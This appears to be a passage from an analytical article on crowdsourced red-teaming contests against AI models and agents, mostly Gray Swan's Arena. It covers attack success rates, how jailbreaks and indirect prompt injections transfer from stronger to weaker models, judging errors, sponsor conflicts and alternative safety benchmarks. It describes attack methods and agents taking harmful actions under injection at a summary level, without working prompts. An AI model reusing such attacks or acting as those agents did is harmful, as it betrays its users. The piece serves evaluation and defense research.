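After each contest, the researchers replayed selected successful attacks against a range of models. In the spring 2025 study, a single attack per behavior succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behavior, most models failed on nearly all behaviors. This was also true of models that had not been in the contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

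The IPI study showed that attacks carry over mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 sample is small, but the spring 2025 study found the same pattern. An attack that beats a strong model therefore also threatens many other companies' products.

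Some attacks also worked across very different tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one contestant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### Why the rates don't show a trend

The newest results come from Hazard Hunt, in November 2026. On its tracker, Gray Swan reports rates from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The page also gives an average of 2.8%, but this may not be for Hazard Hunt alone, because it appears in the same ambiguous block as the count of 4,508 red-teamers.

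| Contest | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate | One attempt is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming, spring 2025 | 22 | 1.47% | 6.49% | A chat |
| First IPI contest, late 2025 | 13 | 0.5% | 8.5% | A chat, with duplicates removed |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% | 11.4% | A message |

The contests counted attempts differently, so this table does not by itself show that the best models are improving while the worst are getting weaker. If a contestant sends ten messages in a chat and only the last one works, the success rate is 100% per chat and 10% per message. In the IPI contest alone, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted for judging.

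The models, behaviors, contestants and definition of a successful attack changed from one contest to the next. A model could have a lower attack success rate because it was safer, because its tasks were harder to attack or because fewer skilled people took part.

Running the same attacks on an old model and a new one is a better test of progress. In the IPI study, 45% of the replayed attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Even this comparison favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having beaten Gemini 3 Pro.

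Fredrikson told Kahn that in the 2024 championship, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. He thinks models have become harder to break since then, and he is in a good position to judge, but the published contest rates aren't enough to confirm it.

### What a 1% success rate means

A model can resist almost every attack and still fail in every contest, because contestants make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. At 0.3%, the lowest rate in Hazard Hunt, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

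Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 325 for each of the 37 behaviors if they spread their effort evenly. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have failed to produce about seven of the behaviors, but they failed to produce 24. Uneven effort could explain part of the difference, but some behaviors were probably much harder to produce than others. An average rate overstates how often attempts at the hard behaviors succeed and understates it for the easy ones.

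Contestants also improve their chances by learning from their failures and reusing whatever works. But someone who repeats a hopeless idea 100 times gains very little. Some luck is involved too, because many attacks that worked once failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

For the same reasons, the margins of error in the IPI paper are probably too small. Its 95% confidence interval for tool-using agents is only 4.68% to 4.96%. The calculation appears to count every chat as separate evidence, although many chats came from the same people trying variations on one attack.

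Estimating a real product's risk from these rates is harder still. Contestants in the IPI contest could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-attempt attacks. That seems too strong, because a well-funded team might do better than 464 people competing for $40,000.

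The researchers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, so a product with those filters would presumably be harder to attack. This seems to conflict with Fredrikson's statement to Kahn that every model on the public Arena is guardrailed. He may have meant the model's safety training, or Gray Swan may have changed its practice by 2026.

### Contestants choose their targets

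Arena contestants attack the models they expect to win something from, so the models don't all face the same number of attacks from the same people, as they would in a laboratory test. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew about 119,000 chats, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Only unique breaks counted on the leaderboard, so people probably finished with the weak models quickly and spent the rest of the month on the strong ones. In the IPI contest, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more attempts (19,600) than Opus 4.5 (12,000).

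OpenAI's o3 joined the spring contest when contestants already had attacks that worked on other models. The researchers warn that this may have inflated its rate of 2.5%.

Prizes for quantity encourage people to reuse a successful attack with small changes. Removing exact copies from the IPI data did not solve this, since an attack with one word changed still counted as new, so one person with a good template could add dozens of successes to the total. The researchers acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

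Gray Swan tried to limit these problems in the IPI contest by giving each model a different random name for each participant. The site listed the models alphabetically by those names and preselected the first one, so neither a model's reputation nor its place on the page could attract extra attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. This makes the ranking more believable, but the effort still wasn't equal, since contestants could discover by trial and error which targets were easy.

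### Mistakes by the judges

Contestants are paid when the judges accept their submissions, but accepted submissions do not always produce the target behavior. In spring 2025, code checked some submissions and three AI models voted on others. The researchers later reviewed a sample and found accepted breaks that did not meet the criteria. In one, an agent told not to speak French had repeated one French word 100 times. In another, an agent had sold insulin at an illegal price because it had mistaken the price for a legal one, but the target behavior required a knowing violation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives no overall error rate.

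Appeals are unlikely to correct this kind of mistake, because contestants have a reason to appeal when the judges reject a good break but not to report a bad one of their own that the judges accepted. The total of 62,000 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The benchmark built from the contest should be more reliable because its judge was stricter.

The IPI contest relied less on an AI's opinion. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI judge usually then decided whether the agent's answer revealed the attack. The researchers took the judge's pass mark from earlier contests and didn't test it on the new data. The results could also understate how often attacks worked, because a successful attack that nobody submitted counted as a failure.

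### Sponsors with something at stake

Developers help pay for contests that can make their own models look bad. Gray Swan kept seven models anonymous after the spring 2025 contest. Their rates ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%, in the middle of the table, so the secrecy did not hide the worst results, though it did prevent customers from knowing whose models these were. Google DeepMind and Amazon both had models in the contest, but none was listed under either company's name in the published table, so each must have made at least one of the seven.

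Anthropic's role in the IPI contest also calls for some caution about the results. It proposed the contest and made suggestions about the design and the paper, and its Opus 4.5 then had the best result. There is no sign that Anthropic influenced the scores, and Claude models had also done best in spring 2025, when UK AISI was the main sponsor. Amazon worked on the scenarios, yet 51% of the replayed attacks succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier, the second-highest rate among the models in the contest.

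Outside judges, such as UK AISI in the spring 2025 appeals, are Gray Swan's best safeguard. For the IPI contest, UK AISI and CAISI commented on the scoring and received the full data, so they could check the results. They also co-authored the paper, so they were more partners than independent auditors.

Gray Swan has an independence policy and promises to publish every result from the benchmarks on its tracker, but it also has a commercial interest in the tracker. An update on December 2, 2026 added benchmark results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet," apparently the company's own adaptation of the model that did worst in Hazard Hunt. If Gray Swan sells that version, it will be using its own test to evaluate a product it sells.

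Other researchers can check only part of the work. Gray Swan released the IPI contest's test environment, where anyone can try their own attacks, and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. It kept nearly all the other attacks private. This is sensible because the strongest ones carry over well to other models, but it means people outside the partnership can't recalculate the published rates.

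### How other kinds of testing compare

A fixed benchmark avoids several of these problems because every model gets the same questions. In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when common attack methods are used. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

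A fixed test is limited because its attacks don't adapt to the model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, remarks published by the research organization FAR.AI, Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues that a good score on such tests can give a false sense of security. He was promoting the Arena as the alternative, but his point has independent support. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and others, as evidence that attacks adapted to a defense can easily get past it, even when its designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

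Automated attackers can also adapt, and they can test every model equally. Gray Swan's own product Shade does this, and developers already use it to evaluate new models. A useful comparison would have Shade and the crowd attack the same models with the same number of attempts, to show what people find that software misses.

FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack instead of its success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For someone worried about serious misuse, a price is easier to interpret than a success rate. But FAR.AI covered far fewer models than the Arena does, and a narrower set of harms.

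Another option is to count how many people succeed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest run by the bug bounty company HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part, all facing the same 11 challenges. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defense. The share of people who succeed shows how much skill an attack takes, which an attack success rate can't show when a few experts produce many of the breaks.

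The Arena's biggest weakness may be that it counts a break after a single success. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner's account, describes a stricter standard. On the second day of that contest, the organizers added a top level that required hundreds of samples, enough to show a statistically significant tendency to misbehave. This would separate dependable attacks from lucky ones, but each result takes much more work. Dziemian and colleagues agree that testing each attack several times would be better, but found it impractical in a contest with more than a quarter of a million attempts.
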